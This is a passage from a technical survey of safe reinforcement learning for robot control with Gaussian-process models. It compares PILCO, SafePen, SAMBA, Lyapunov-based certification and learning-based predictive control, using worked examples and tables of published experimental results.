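so it is 0 at the target and close to 1 anywhere far away. The width $\sigma_c$ was 0.25 m for the simulated cart and pole. The average of this cost over a Gaussian state has a closed form, which shows how PILCO treats uncertainty. In one dimension, a predicted state 1 m from the target costs 0.999 if its standard deviation is 0.1 m, but only 0.91 if it is 0.5 m, because the wider distribution has some chance of reaching the target. At the target the preference reverses, and the same two standard deviations cost 0.07 and 0.55.

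PILCO therefore explores without being explicitly programmed to. While it is far from its goal, it tends to choose actions with uncertain results. This helps it learn quickly, but a safe learner needs to do roughly the opposite, and nothing in the original cost function makes PILCO do so.

To improve the policy, PILCO differentiates the expected cost $\mathcal E_t$ at each step with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$:

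$$\frac{d\mathcal E_t}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \mathcal E_t}{\partial\mu_t}\frac{d\mu_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial \mathcal E_t}{\partial\Sigma_t}\frac{d\Sigma_t}{d\theta}.$$

The mean and covariance at each step depend on the policy and on the mean and covariance at the step before, so their derivatives can be computed step by step through the episode with the chain rule, using an exact formula for every term. These exact derivatives allow policies with many parameters, 1,816 in one experiment. Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take at least that many extra predicted episodes for every improvement. Methods that sample trajectories usually do without gradients, and Deisenroth and colleagues put their practical limit at a few tens of parameters.

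The search finds only a local optimum. If none of the predicted distributions comes near the target, the cost is flat, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

### Experiments from 2011 to 2015

The published results covered two real machines and several simulated ones.

| Task | State coordinates | Policy parameters | Trials | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, real | 4 | 305 | at most 10 | 17.5 s |
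| Cart with double pendulum, simulated | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Unicycle, simulated | 12 | 28 | about 20 | 20–30 s |
| Robot arm stacking blocks, real | 3 | 16 per block | 10 per block | 50 s per block |

On the real cart, PILCO had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Deisenroth and Rasmussen compared its interaction time with the figures for seven earlier algorithms, published between 1999 and 2010, that had learned the cart and pole from scratch. PILCO needed at least ten times less, even though two of the seven only had to balance the pole. That was a large advance in 2011, but the comparison doesn't cover later algorithms.

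The robot arm cost about $370 and had no sensors for its own pose, so a depth camera measured the position of the block in its gripper. PILCO learned a separate controller for each of five blocks. Tapping the arm's base made the gripper swing by about 2 cm, so the GPs' fitted noise levels of 0.5 to 2 cm were plausible. After ten trials per block, the arm brought the block to within roughly the noise level of its target. Learning to stack the whole tower took 230 seconds of interaction, since the controllers shared their first trial.

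The unicycle is the best evidence that GPs can work with more than three or four state coordinates. It had 12, plus two torques, and the final policy kept it upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs. Some of the failures were unavoidable because the motors were too weak to recover from the most extreme starting positions. But the task was to stay upright, and a linear policy was enough, so the model only had to be accurate in a small part of the 12-dimensional space. Deisenroth and Rasmussen say that efficiency in high dimensions depends on how complex the dynamics and the controller are.

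### What moment matching costs

With $n$ data points, $D$ input dimensions and $E$ predicted coordinates, one step of moment matching takes time proportional to $n^2E^2D$. The algorithm fills an $n\times n$ matrix for every pair of predicted coordinates, and each entry takes about $D$ operations. Doubling the data therefore quadruples the computation. By the same formula, one step for the unicycle takes about 25 times as long as one for the cart and pole with the same amount of data. PILCO repeats this calculation for every step of every predicted episode during the policy search.

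Linearisation takes time proportional to $n^2ED$, and Deisenroth and colleagues measured it as five to ten times faster than moment matching. They kept moment matching because it learned more reliably, and switched to a sparse approximation of the GP once they had 300 data points. The simulated cart and pole, measured ten times a second, produces 300 points in 30 seconds.

Part of this computation comes from PILCO's particular choices, and another GP model could reduce it. In a master's thesis, *Control of Dynamical Systems via Deep Kernel Learning*, Tan (2023) passed the inputs through a neural network before the kernel and replaced moment matching with the unscented transform, which sends a few chosen points through the model and computes a mean and covariance from the results. Tan reports predictions about ten times faster than PILCO's. On the mountain car, a simple benchmark in which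 a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, learning took almost 50% fewer interactions on average. Other researchers have replaced the GP with a neural network.

### Checking a policy before it runs

The first way of adding a constraint was to put it in the cost. Deisenroth and colleagues penalized collisions in a version of the robot-arm task with obstacles. The arm never hit any obstacles, even during training, and it kept well away from them while the model was still uncertain. But somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and a high enough reward can outweigh it.

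Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, added a separate check. From the predicted Gaussians, their algorithm SafePen estimates the probability that the system stays in the safe set $S$ for the whole episode:

$$Q(\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\int_S \mathcal N(x;\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,dx.$$

The policy search maximises $R(\theta)+\xi\,Q(\theta)$, where $R$ is the expected reward and $\xi$ is the weight on safety. Before running the policy on the system, SafePen compares $Q$ with a threshold, for example 0.9. If $Q$ is too low, SafePen doesn't run the policy, but raises $\xi$ and starts the search again. If $Q$ is well above the threshold, SafePen runs the policy and lowers $\xi$, so the next search gives more weight to reward.

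SafePen was tested on three simulated tasks against plain PILCO and PILCO with a fixed penalty. In the first, a car must cross a junction without being in it at the same time as another car. In the second, which has seven state variables, a shared air supply must warm one room from 15 °C to 20 °C without heating the neighbouring room above 20.5 °C. In the third, called Swimmer, a robot with two joints and eight state variables must move through a viscous fluid while keeping its joint angles within a limit.

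| Task | Method | Episodes with a violation | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Penalty, weight 1 | 614 of 720 | cost 5.06 |
| | Penalty, weight 10 | 32 of 720 | cost 9.87 |
| | Penalty, weight 20 | 81 of 720 | cost 9.96 |
| | SafePen | 30 of 526 | cost 8.89 |
| Two rooms | Plain PILCO | 4.5 of 5 | error 0.94 °C |
| | Penalty, weight 2 | 0 of 5 | error 1.24 °C |
| | SafePen | 0 of 5 | error 0.95 °C |
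| Swimmer | Penalty, weight 1 | 7.4 of 10 | return 10.63 |
| | Penalty, weight 10 | 0.3 of 10 | return 4.80 |
| | SafePen | 1.0 of 10 | return 7.63 |

The junction figures are totals over 48 runs, and the others are averages over ten. SafePen's main advantage was that nobody had to tune the penalty weight. At the junction, 5.7% of its trials ended in a collision, against 4.4% for the best fixed penalty, so its check did not make individual trials safer than a well-tuned penalty did, though SafePen did achieve a lower cost. In one of the 48 runs, SafePen never found a policy that passed the check, so it never ran one.

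On Swimmer, SafePen violated the limit in an average of 1.0 out of ten episodes, exactly the permitted rate. The standard deviation between runs was also 1.0, so some runs must have exceeded that rate. These counts exclude the ten episodes of random actions that supplied the initial data, during which the check offers no protection.

### How far to trust the predicted probability

Polymenakos and colleagues claim only that a policy is safe according to the current GP model. Their threshold of 0.9, unlike the $1-\delta$ of the confidence theorem, has no proof connecting it to the real system, and several approximations separate it from that system.

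One approximation is the Gaussian shape of each predicted state. Another is the product in the formula for $Q$, which treats safety at different steps as independent. If each of 50 steps is safe with probability 99%, the product is 61%. The true probability of a safe episode could be as high as 99%, if all the violations fall in the same 1% of episodes, or as low as 50%, if every violation falls in a different episode. A car that is in danger at one moment is usually still in danger half a second later, so the product will often be too low.

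A more serious error is that PILCO treats the model's uncertainty as noise, with an independent error at every step, which can make the prediction too optimistic. But the real transition function is fixed, so if the model underestimates the effect of a push once, it will underestimate it again when the same push recurs.

Suppose the cart receives the same push 25 times, and the GP's standard deviation for the resulting change in velocity is 0.1. Because the dynamics function is fixed, the error is the same each time, so the standard deviation of the total change is 2.5. The final velocity then has a 69% chance of being more than 1 unit from its prediction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 and the chance to about 5%.

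Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that this treatment can underestimate model uncertainty. But they say that moment matching usually overestimates uncertainty, and that the predicted distributions in their simulations were mostly not overconfident. This is reasonable support for using PILCO to learn a swing-up, where a bad prediction means one more trial, but weak support for using it as a safety check, because the two errors may not cancel on a new system.

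### SAMBA and the worst outcomes

*SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues, 2022) kept PILCO's outer loop but dropped moment matching. It samples whole trajectories from the GP and trains a neural-network policy on them, so the distribution of predicted states can have any shape. But it still draws each step separately from the GP's prediction, so the model error is independent from one step to the next.

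Its constraint uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of cases. The robot that spends ten steps on the floor in one episode out of ten has an expected cost of 1, but its CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is 10. A CVaR limit therefore restricts rare, high-cost failures that a limit on expected cost can allow. It still permits violations as long as the average cost over the worst cases stays below the limit.

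SAMBA also rewards exploration, but mainly near the data it has already collected. It scores an input by how much the GP's prediction there changes when one data point is left out, averaged over the data points. This score is close to zero far from the data. Rewarding uncertainty instead would send the policy into dangerous regions, where a safe learner has little data and its model is most uncertain. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues concede that SAMBA's caution could prevent learning on a harder task, such as teaching a humanoid robot to run.

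On five simulated tasks, SAMBA used between 500 and 5,000 samples, while the algorithms without a dynamics model used a million each. On a cart with a double pendulum, the total safety cost during training was 52 for SAMBA and 65,000 for the best of those algorithms. Most of that difference comes from the GP's data efficiency. Even a PILCO variant with no safety constraint had a training cost of only 97, because it needed so few trials.

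The constraint made more difference to the finished policies. On the same task, the unconstrained PILCO variant spent about 7,100 of 10,000 test steps in the unsafe region, and SAMBA spent about 850. SAMBA met its CVaR limit on all four tasks where the paper reports that check, but it still spent 8.5% to 13% of its test steps on those tasks in unsafe regions. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues accepted some violations because a guarantee of total safety would need strong assumptions about the dynamics or a safe starting policy.

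## Certifying a stable region with a Lyapunov function

Five years before SAMBA, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) assumed a safe starting policy and a known limit on how fast the dynamics can change. Under these assumptions, its guarantee has no time limit and needs predictions only one step ahead. The method therefore avoids both PILCO's chains of approximate predictions and the search for the worst case over whole trajectories.

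### Regions of attraction

Suppose a motor has to hold a pendulum upright. The pendulum's state is its angle from the vertical and its angular velocity, both zero at the target. Because the motor's torque is limited, the pendulum falls beyond a certain tilt whatever the policy does. For a given policy, a region of attraction is a set of states from which the pendulum always returns to the target without leaving the set. Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as staying inside such a region. The region depends on the unknown dynamics and on the policy, so a bad policy change can shrink it.

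Checking this definition directly would mean following every trajectory forever. A Lyapunov function replaces that with a test of single steps. It is a smooth function $v$ that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height above the bottom of a bowl. Its level set $\mathcal V(c)$ contains all the states with $v(x)\le c$. If

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<v(x)$$

for every state in $\mathcal V(c)$ except the target, then $\mathcal V(c)$ is a region of attraction under the policy $\pi$. To leave the set, the system would have to climb above $c$, but every step takes it downhill.

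Finding a suitable $v$ is often difficult. For a mechanical system, the energy is a good candidate. Reinforcement learning supplies another one, the total future cost of following the policy. If every step away from the target has a positive cost $r$, one step reduces the remaining total by exactly that cost:

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)=v(x)-r(x,\pi(x)).$$

This holds for the true dynamics and undiscounted costs. A cost computed from a learned model is only a candidate Lyapunov function, and the algorithm still has to test it.

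Stability alone does not enforce other constraints. If the pendulum must also stay within 20 degrees of the vertical, the engineer has to choose $c$ small enough that the level set contains no state with a larger angle.

### Testing the decrease on a grid

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a known prior model and an unknown error, which the GP learns. They assume that the system itself is deterministic and that only the measurements are noisy. A calibrated GP then gives an upper limit on the value of $v$ after one step:

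$$\bar v_n(x,u)=v\big(\mu_n(x,u)\big)+L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u).$$

Here $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$, and $\sigma_n$ is the sum of the standard deviations for all the state coordinates. If $\bar v_n(x,\pi(x))$ is below $v(x)$, then $v$ decreases under every transition inside the GP's bounds.

A computer cannot repeat this test at infinitely many states, so the algorithm covers the state space with a grid. Let $\tau$ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, adding up the differences in all the coordinates. Every grid point in $\mathcal V(c)$ must pass a stricter test,

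$$\bar v_n(x,\pi(x))<v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau,\qquad L_{\Delta v}=L_vL_f(1+L_\pi)+L_v,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.

The margin covers the gaps between grid points. Moving a distance $\tau$ away from a grid point changes $v(x)$ by at most $L_v\tau$ and the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so state and action together change by at most $(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The next state then changes by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and the value of $v$ there changes by at most $L_vL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The two changes in $v$ add up to at most $L_{\Delta v}\tau$.

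As a one-dimensional example, let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, let the next state be $x+u$, and let the policy be $u=-x/2$. With $v=x^2$, the constants are $L_v=2$, $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, so the margin is $5\tau$. At $x=0.4$, $v$ is 0.16 and its predicted next value is 0.04. If $\beta_n\sigma_n$ is 0.02, the upper limit on the next value is 0.08, so $v$ is certain to fall by at least 0.08. The point is certified if $\tau$ is below 0.016, which requires grid points less than 0.032 apart. At $x=0.2$, the same uncertainty gives an upper limit of 0.05, above the current value of 0.04. No grid is fine enough to certify that point, so certifying it requires more data.

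More data do not help very close to the target either, because $v$ is too small there to fall by the whole margin. In the example with $\tau=0.004$, the test fails for every $x$ within about 0.16 of the target, even if the dynamics are known exactly. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat a small starting set around the target as certified from the beginning, so the test does not have to pass there.

### Improving the policy and collecting data

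The starting set comes from an initial policy that stabilises the system near the target. An engineer might design it from the prior model, which is usually accurate for small deviations. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy, using the current GP.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which every grid point in $\mathcal V(c)$ passes the test.
3. Consider every state $x$ in $\mathcal V(c)$ and action $u$ for which $\bar v_n(x,u)\le c$. Among these pairs, choose the one with the widest interval for $v(f(x,u))$.
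4. Drive the system to that state, apply the action, add the measurement to the GP and return control to the certified policy.

An exploratory action may increase $v$, provided that the next state is certain to be inside the level set. Suppose the certified set in the example is $|x|\le0.4$, so $c=0.16$. From $x=0.2$, an action of $+0.1$ leads to a predicted state of 0.3, where $v=0.09$. If $\beta_n\sigma_n$ is 0.03, the upper limit on $v$ is 0.15, which is below $c$, so the algorithm may try the action. An action of $+0.2$ is too large because its predicted state is already on the boundary.

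Ideally, the first step would search all sufficiently smooth policies for the one with the largest certified level set, but that search is intractable. In practice, the algorithm uses gradient descent on the predicted long-term cost plus a penalty based on the decrease test. This shortcut does not weaken the safety argument, because the second step certifies the new policy before the system uses it. If the certified region shrinks, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy. The calculations also don't have to run in real time, since a certified policy remains safe for any number of steps.

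### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem applies to an idealised version of the algorithm that can solve the policy search exactly. It gives three guarantees that hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every certified level set lies inside the true region of attraction of its policy, and no measurement takes the system out of that region. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has explored at least as much as an oracle that starts from the same set, has the same Lipschitz constants, and can learn $v(f(x,u))$ to within $\varepsilon$ at any state-action pair it can safely try.

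The theorem requires the initial safe policy, a given Lyapunov function, known Lipschitz constants and a bound on the RKHS norm of the model error. The algorithm must also measure the full state. If random disturbances never stopped, the system would not settle at the target. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) handles that case by certifying a probability of attraction instead.

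The exploration result also assumes that the algorithm can bring the system to any certified state it selects for measurement. Resetting the system to chosen states would satisfy this assumption, although Berkenkamp and colleagues do not explicitly require resets. With the certified policy, nobody has to pick up a fallen pendulum, but the policy only moves the pendulum towards the upright position and may not reach a particular combination of angle and velocity. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any safe exploration in practice. The safety result doesn't depend on reaching every certified state, because visiting fewer states reduces what the algorithm learns without adding risk.

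The theorem also bounds the number of measurements the algorithm needs. This bound grows at least in proportion to the number of state-action pairs on the grid that the oracle can reach, so a large grid weakens the exploration guarantee and increases the computation it requires.

### The inverted-pendulum experiment

The published test used a simulated pendulum with two state coordinates and a torque limit. The prior model was a linear approximation that assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy applied too little torque and was safe only in a small region. The GP combined linear and Matérn kernels to learn the prior model's error. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the policy's predicted future cost served as the Lyapunov function.

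After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. The learned policy controlled the pendulum far better than the initial policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theoretical intervals too conservative and fixed $\beta_n$ at 2. They say that this makes the decrease highly probable at each state separately, but not at every state simultaneously, so the theorem doesn't apply to the experiment. With the same constant, more than a quarter of the SafeOpt runs by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tried something unsafe. The other main simplification was to use local Lipschitz constants for $v$ instead of one global constant, which keeps the guarantee and speeds up exploration. The experiment shows that the method can work on a small problem with a reasonable prior model, but one simulated pendulum is little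 evidence of how often setting $\beta_n$ to 2 would fail elsewhere.

### What the grid costs

A grid with 100 points per axis has $100^d$ points for $d$ state dimensions. The number of points needed grows even faster, because $\tau$ sums the distances along all the axes. If the Lipschitz constants stay the same, the number of points per axis has to grow in proportion to $d$ to keep the same margin as in two dimensions.

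| State dimensions | 100 points per axis | Same margin as in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | $10^4$ |
| 4 | $10^8$ | $1.6\times10^9$ |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | $7\times10^{14}$ |
| 11 | $10^{22}$ | $1.4\times10^{30}$ |

Only the points inside the level set need testing, but that is still too many. A ball that just fits into the box contains 79% of the box's volume in two dimensions and 0.09% in eleven. In eleven dimensions, this leaves about $10^{19}$ of the $10^{22}$ points, which would take about 300,000 years to test at a million per second.

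This limit comes from the certificate and would remain with a different dynamics model. The margin $L_{\Delta v}\tau$ does not depend on the GP. If the dynamics were known exactly, $\sigma_n$ would be zero, but the algorithm would still have to test every grid point. Berkenkamp and colleagues need a GP only for their exploration result and say that any well-calibrated model is enough for safety. With less than a minute of data, a GP in PILCO learned to predict a unicycle's 12 state coordinates well enough to balance it, but certifying the result would need a grid of $10^{24}$ points.

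The GP affects how much computation each test takes, and a more uncertain model needs a finer grid because it leaves less room for the margin that covers states between grid points. Neither effect explains why the number of grid points grows exponentially with the state dimension. A controller that plans online from its current state doesn't need a grid.

### Certificates without a uniform grid

Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid whose cells are larger where $v$ falls more steeply. In the one-dimensional example with known dynamics, $v$ falls by $0.75x^2$, so a cell at $x=0.8$ can be four times as wide as one at $x=0.4$. This saves many points, but the number of cells can still grow exponentially with the dimension.

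*Sum-of-squares* methods don't need a grid. They prove the required inequality for all states at once by writing it in terms of polynomials that are sums of squares and so can never be negative. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) applies this to a GP by requiring the Lyapunov function to decrease for every model error within a multiple of the GP's standard deviation. These methods are restricted to polynomials, which describe some systems badly.

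A neural network can represent a more flexible Lyapunov function. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, trained one to match the shape of a pendulum's true region of attraction. The network certified more of that region than a quadratic function, whose level sets are always ellipses, or a sum-of-squares polynomial computed without the torque limit. A larger certified region gives a safe learner more room to explore. But they still checked the decrease condition on a grid, so their method does not reduce the computation needed in higher dimensions.

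Neural-network verifiers can require less computation than a fixed grid. A typical verifier bounds the change in $v$ over a whole box of states. If the bound is too loose to prove a decrease, the verifier splits the box and tries again, which amounts to an adaptive grid with sharper bounds. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used such a method to certify a region of attraction for a simulated quadrotor with six state coordinates.

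In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) worked in continuous time, where the bounds are harder to calculate. They needed at most about four seconds for each two-dimensional system, but most of a day for four dimensions. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) used a Lyapunov network that is linear within each of many regions and checked the regions in parallel.

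| Work | System | State dimensions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | convergence proved | 21 hours |
| | Planar quadrotor | 6 | proved only that the system stays in a set | 58 hours |
| | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | sampled trajectories, no proof | not given |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm with two joints | 4 | stability proved | 53 minutes |
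| | Epidemic on a network | 10 | stability proved | 77 seconds |

The times come from different hardware, and those of Yarbrough and colleagues include the search for the Lyapunov function. All the proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, as does the grid method. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) point out in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that, for their own verifier, such an exclusion can leave convergence to the target itself unproved.

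The largest of these nonlinear systems with a formal proof is the epidemic model, which has ten dimensions. Its proof needed only 107 regions, whereas a uniform grid with 100 points per axis would have $10^{20}$ points. But the four-dimensional robot arm needed 3,010 regions and took about 40 times as long, so dimension alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking this kind of Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

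Methods that accept a weaker guarantee can handle much higher dimensions. *SCORE* (2026) reports a statistical certificate for a 500-dimensional linear system, based on random exploration of the state space. For a stable linear system with known dynamics, though, standard linear algebra produces an exact Lyapunov function without any search.

Li et al. and Yarbrough et al. assume the dynamics are known, but a safe learner must also account for error in its model. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to what a GP model requires because its method certifies stability under any disturbance below a state-dependent limit. A GP's interval could provide that limit. The paper reports that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the state dimension.

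Replacing the GP with a neural network doesn't remove the verification problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a small network approximates a planar quadrotor, and the verifier has to prove that the Lyapunov function decreases throughout rings of states around the target. The proof applies to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between it and the network.

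A learner must repeat the verification whenever it changes its policy. Li and colleagues needed 21 hours to complete it for the cart and pole. At that rate, verifying after each of the 50 measurements in the pendulum experiment would take about 44 days.

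## Predictive control that keeps every plausible trajectory safe

The Lyapunov method certifies a policy for a whole region of states before the system uses it. Model predictive control (MPC) instead plans a short sequence of actions from the current state at every step, applies the first action, and then plans again. It needs no grid because it only has to prove that the current plan is safe, but it has to predict several steps ahead, which the Lyapunov test avoids.

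*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) introduced a way to make such predictions with guaranteed bounds. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) added a second prediction rule and a way to learn tasks in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, they use a GP to learn the error $g$ of a known prior model $h$ and assume that the system has no random disturbances. The planner must also know the exact state.

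The safety requirement is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state and action satisfies the constraints for as long as the system runs. MPC with probabilistic constraints usually guarantees only that each step, taken separately, is safe with high probability.

### Always having a way back

The method needs a backup policy, which is a simple controller that someone already trusts. It also needs a safe set of states from which this policy never breaks a constraint. For a car on a motorway, Koller and colleagues suggest a linear controller that keeps the car near the centre of its lane. In the 2018 version, the safe set had to be invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it under the backup policy. The 2019 version lets the system leave the set as long as the constraints still hold.

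At every step the controller does the following:

1. Search for $T$ actions such that all the states they could lead to satisfy the constraints, and all the possible final states lie in the safe set.
2. If the search succeeds, apply the first of these actions.
3. If it fails, apply the next action of the last successful plan. Once that plan runs out, use the backup policy.
4. Add the new measurement to the GP and start again.

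Suppose the controller has found a safe plan with $T=4$ actions and applied the first. The remaining three actions still lead into the safe set, where the backup policy can take over, so the controller has a complete safe plan even if every later search fails. The only assumption is that the GP's intervals contain the true dynamics at the inputs the plans use.

Control engineers usually want a stronger property, recursive feasibility: if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Koller and colleagues do not prove this. After one step, the old plan is one action too short, and there may be no action to add that keeps every possible final state in the safe set. The system still stays safe, but it may spend much of its time returning to the safe set instead of doing its task.

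### Pushing an ellipsoid through the GP

The planner has to describe all the states that the system could be in after each step. The exact set would have a more complicated shape every time, so Koller and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid,

$$\mathcal E(p,Q)=\{x : (x-p)^\top Q^{-1}(x-p)\le 1\},$$

with centre $p$ and a matrix $Q$ that sets its size and orientation. The first ellipsoid is a single point, the current state.

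To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the method treats the prior model as linear around the centre and the error $g$ as constant, equal to the GP's mean there. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid exactly. The method then bounds everything that this approximation leaves out. For state coordinate $j$ the bound is

$$d_j=\beta\,\sigma_j(\bar z)+\tfrac12 L_{\nabla h,j}\,l^2+L_g\,l,$$

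where $\bar z$ is the state and action at the centre and $l$ is the largest distance from $\bar z$ to any other state and action in the ellipsoid. The first term is the GP's interval at the centre. The second covers the curvature of the prior model, since $L_{\nabla h,j}$ limits how fast its slope can change. The third covers the change in $g$ between the centre and the edge, with $L_g$ as the limit on its slope.

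The bounds $d_j$ form a box. The method encloses this box in an ellipsoid, adds that ellipsoid to the first one, and encloses the sum in another, because the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. Each enclosure includes some states that the system cannot reach. For example, the smallest ellipsoid around a four-dimensional box is twice as wide as the box along every axis.

With one state coordinate, the ellipsoid is an interval. Let the next state be $x+u+g(x,u)$, with $\beta\sigma=0.05$ at every centre and $L_g=0.2$. If the interval has half-width $r$, the next one has half-width $1.2\,r+0.05$, so the half-width grows exponentially.

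A planner can slow this growth by planning corrections along with the actions. Instead of a fixed action $k$, it plans the rule $u=k+K(x-p)$, which pushes the state back towards the centre whenever it deviates. With $K=-0.5$, the factor of 1.2 falls to 0.72. (It isn't 0.7 because the action now varies too, which makes $l$ slightly larger.)

| Steps ahead | Half-width, fixed actions | Half-width, with corrections |
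|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 9.33 | 0.18 |

In real systems, unlike in this example, the GP's standard deviation rises as the plan moves away from the data, and one correction matrix $K$ may not suit every state. Koller and colleagues found it hard to optimise $K$ together with the actions, so they fixed $K$ in advance.

The second prediction rule also linearises the GP's mean, which may give smaller ellipsoids. It replaces $L_g$, a property of the unknown function, with constants for the GP's mean and standard deviation that an engineer can compute from the model.

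### Planning for safety and reward together

Braking takes less time than finishing a lap, so a plan for proving safety can be much shorter than one for estimating long-term reward. Koller and colleagues therefore plan two trajectories at once, which must start with the same action. The safety trajectory covers $T$ steps and uses ellipsoids. The performance trajectory covers $H$ steps, usually more than $T$, and uses approximate Gaussian predictions like those in PILCO.

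Replacing an ordinary planner's choice with the nearest safe action is a simpler design, but it can leave the system stuck. In a small example from Koller and colleagues, a system starts at 0 on a line and may move by −1, 0 or +1. Reaching −1 earns 2 points but is forbidden, and reaching +1 earns 1 point. The planner always chooses −1, and the nearest safe action is 0, so the replacement keeps the system where it is. A planner that accounts for the constraint chooses +1.

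### The pendulum and cart-pole experiments

The first experiment used a simulated pendulum with a torque limit and the same kind of inaccurate prior model as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' test. The controller's only task was to collect informative measurements without letting the pendulum fall. It started with 25 measurements from inside the safe set, and the GP never used more than 150.

The best length for the safety trajectory was four steps. With $T=1$, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe set, and the information gain soon levelled off. With $T=5$, the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe set, so the controller explored too cautiously. Four steps was best both when the pendulum could be placed in any state and when it had to run continuously for 200 steps. A longer plan allows more steps for returning to the safe set, but a fifth step brought no benefit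 even on a system with two state coordinates.

In the second experiment, a simulated cart had to travel from −2 to 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3, without letting its pole fall. The GP began without data. Each run had eight episodes of 50 steps and was repeated six times. The researchers compared their method, with $T=2$, against a cautious MPC that had only the performance trajectory. This baseline used predicted Gaussians to enforce the constraints approximately, an approach others have applied to racing cars.

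| Steps in the performance trajectory | Failures, cautious MPC | Failures, ellipsoid method | Final cost, cautious MPC | Final cost, ellipsoid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The percentages correspond to 42, 5 and 9 failures in 48 episodes. Koller and colleagues attribute the failures at five steps to short-sighted planning. At 15 steps, the solver sometimes found no plan that met the constraints, and the cautious MPC had no fallback. So the old plan and the backup policy may have contributed as much to safety as the ellipsoids.

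At 15 steps, requiring safety raised the final cost by only 7%, though the averages leave out failed episodes. The costs are useful only for comparison, because by the paper's formula a cart that never left its starting point would have a cost of about 108, lower than any in the table.

Zero failures in 48 episodes is a good result, but if the episodes were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these episodes, because the researchers found its multiplier too conservative and set $\beta$ to 2 instead. They also designed the backup policy from the true dynamics, which a real learner would not have.

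### Why the ellipsoids grow too fast

Suppose a push of size $u$ moves a cart by $a\,u$, where the gain $a$ is fixed but unknown and lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If the controller applies a push of 1 and then a push of −1, the cart returns exactly to its starting point, whatever the gain is.

A step-by-step method places the cart between 0.9 and 1.1 after the first push. The second push moves it back by between 0.9 and 1.1, so the final interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Reaching the upper end would require a gain of 1.1 on the way out and 0.9 on the way back, which no single cart can have. After ten such pairs of pushes, the interval runs from −2 to 2, even though the real cart is back where it started.

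The ellipsoids have this flaw because each one describes where the system might be but not which dynamics would have taken it there, so the method has to assume the worst model error again at the next step. PILCO also treats errors at different steps as independent, but it models them as random, so they partly cancel, which worst-case errors never do. Worst-case bounds are accurate when the same error recurs and accumulates, but they are too wide when the errors of any single dynamics function would offset each other.

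Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, propagate intervals instead of ellipsoids and assume that the true function is a random draw from the GP. They propose their bounds as a replacement for the moment-matching safety check in Safe PILCO, an extension of PILCO with constraints. They warn that moment matching tends to underestimate uncertainty, whereas Deisenroth and Rasmussen found it mostly cautious enough in their own simulations. But their method also takes a worst case over the whole interval at every step, so its intervals still grow more than necessary. Replacing the GP in Koller and colleagues' method wouldn't prevent this growth either, because the method uses only a mean and an interval for each prediction, and any model that supplied the same two would lead to the same ellipsoids.

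### Drawing whole functions

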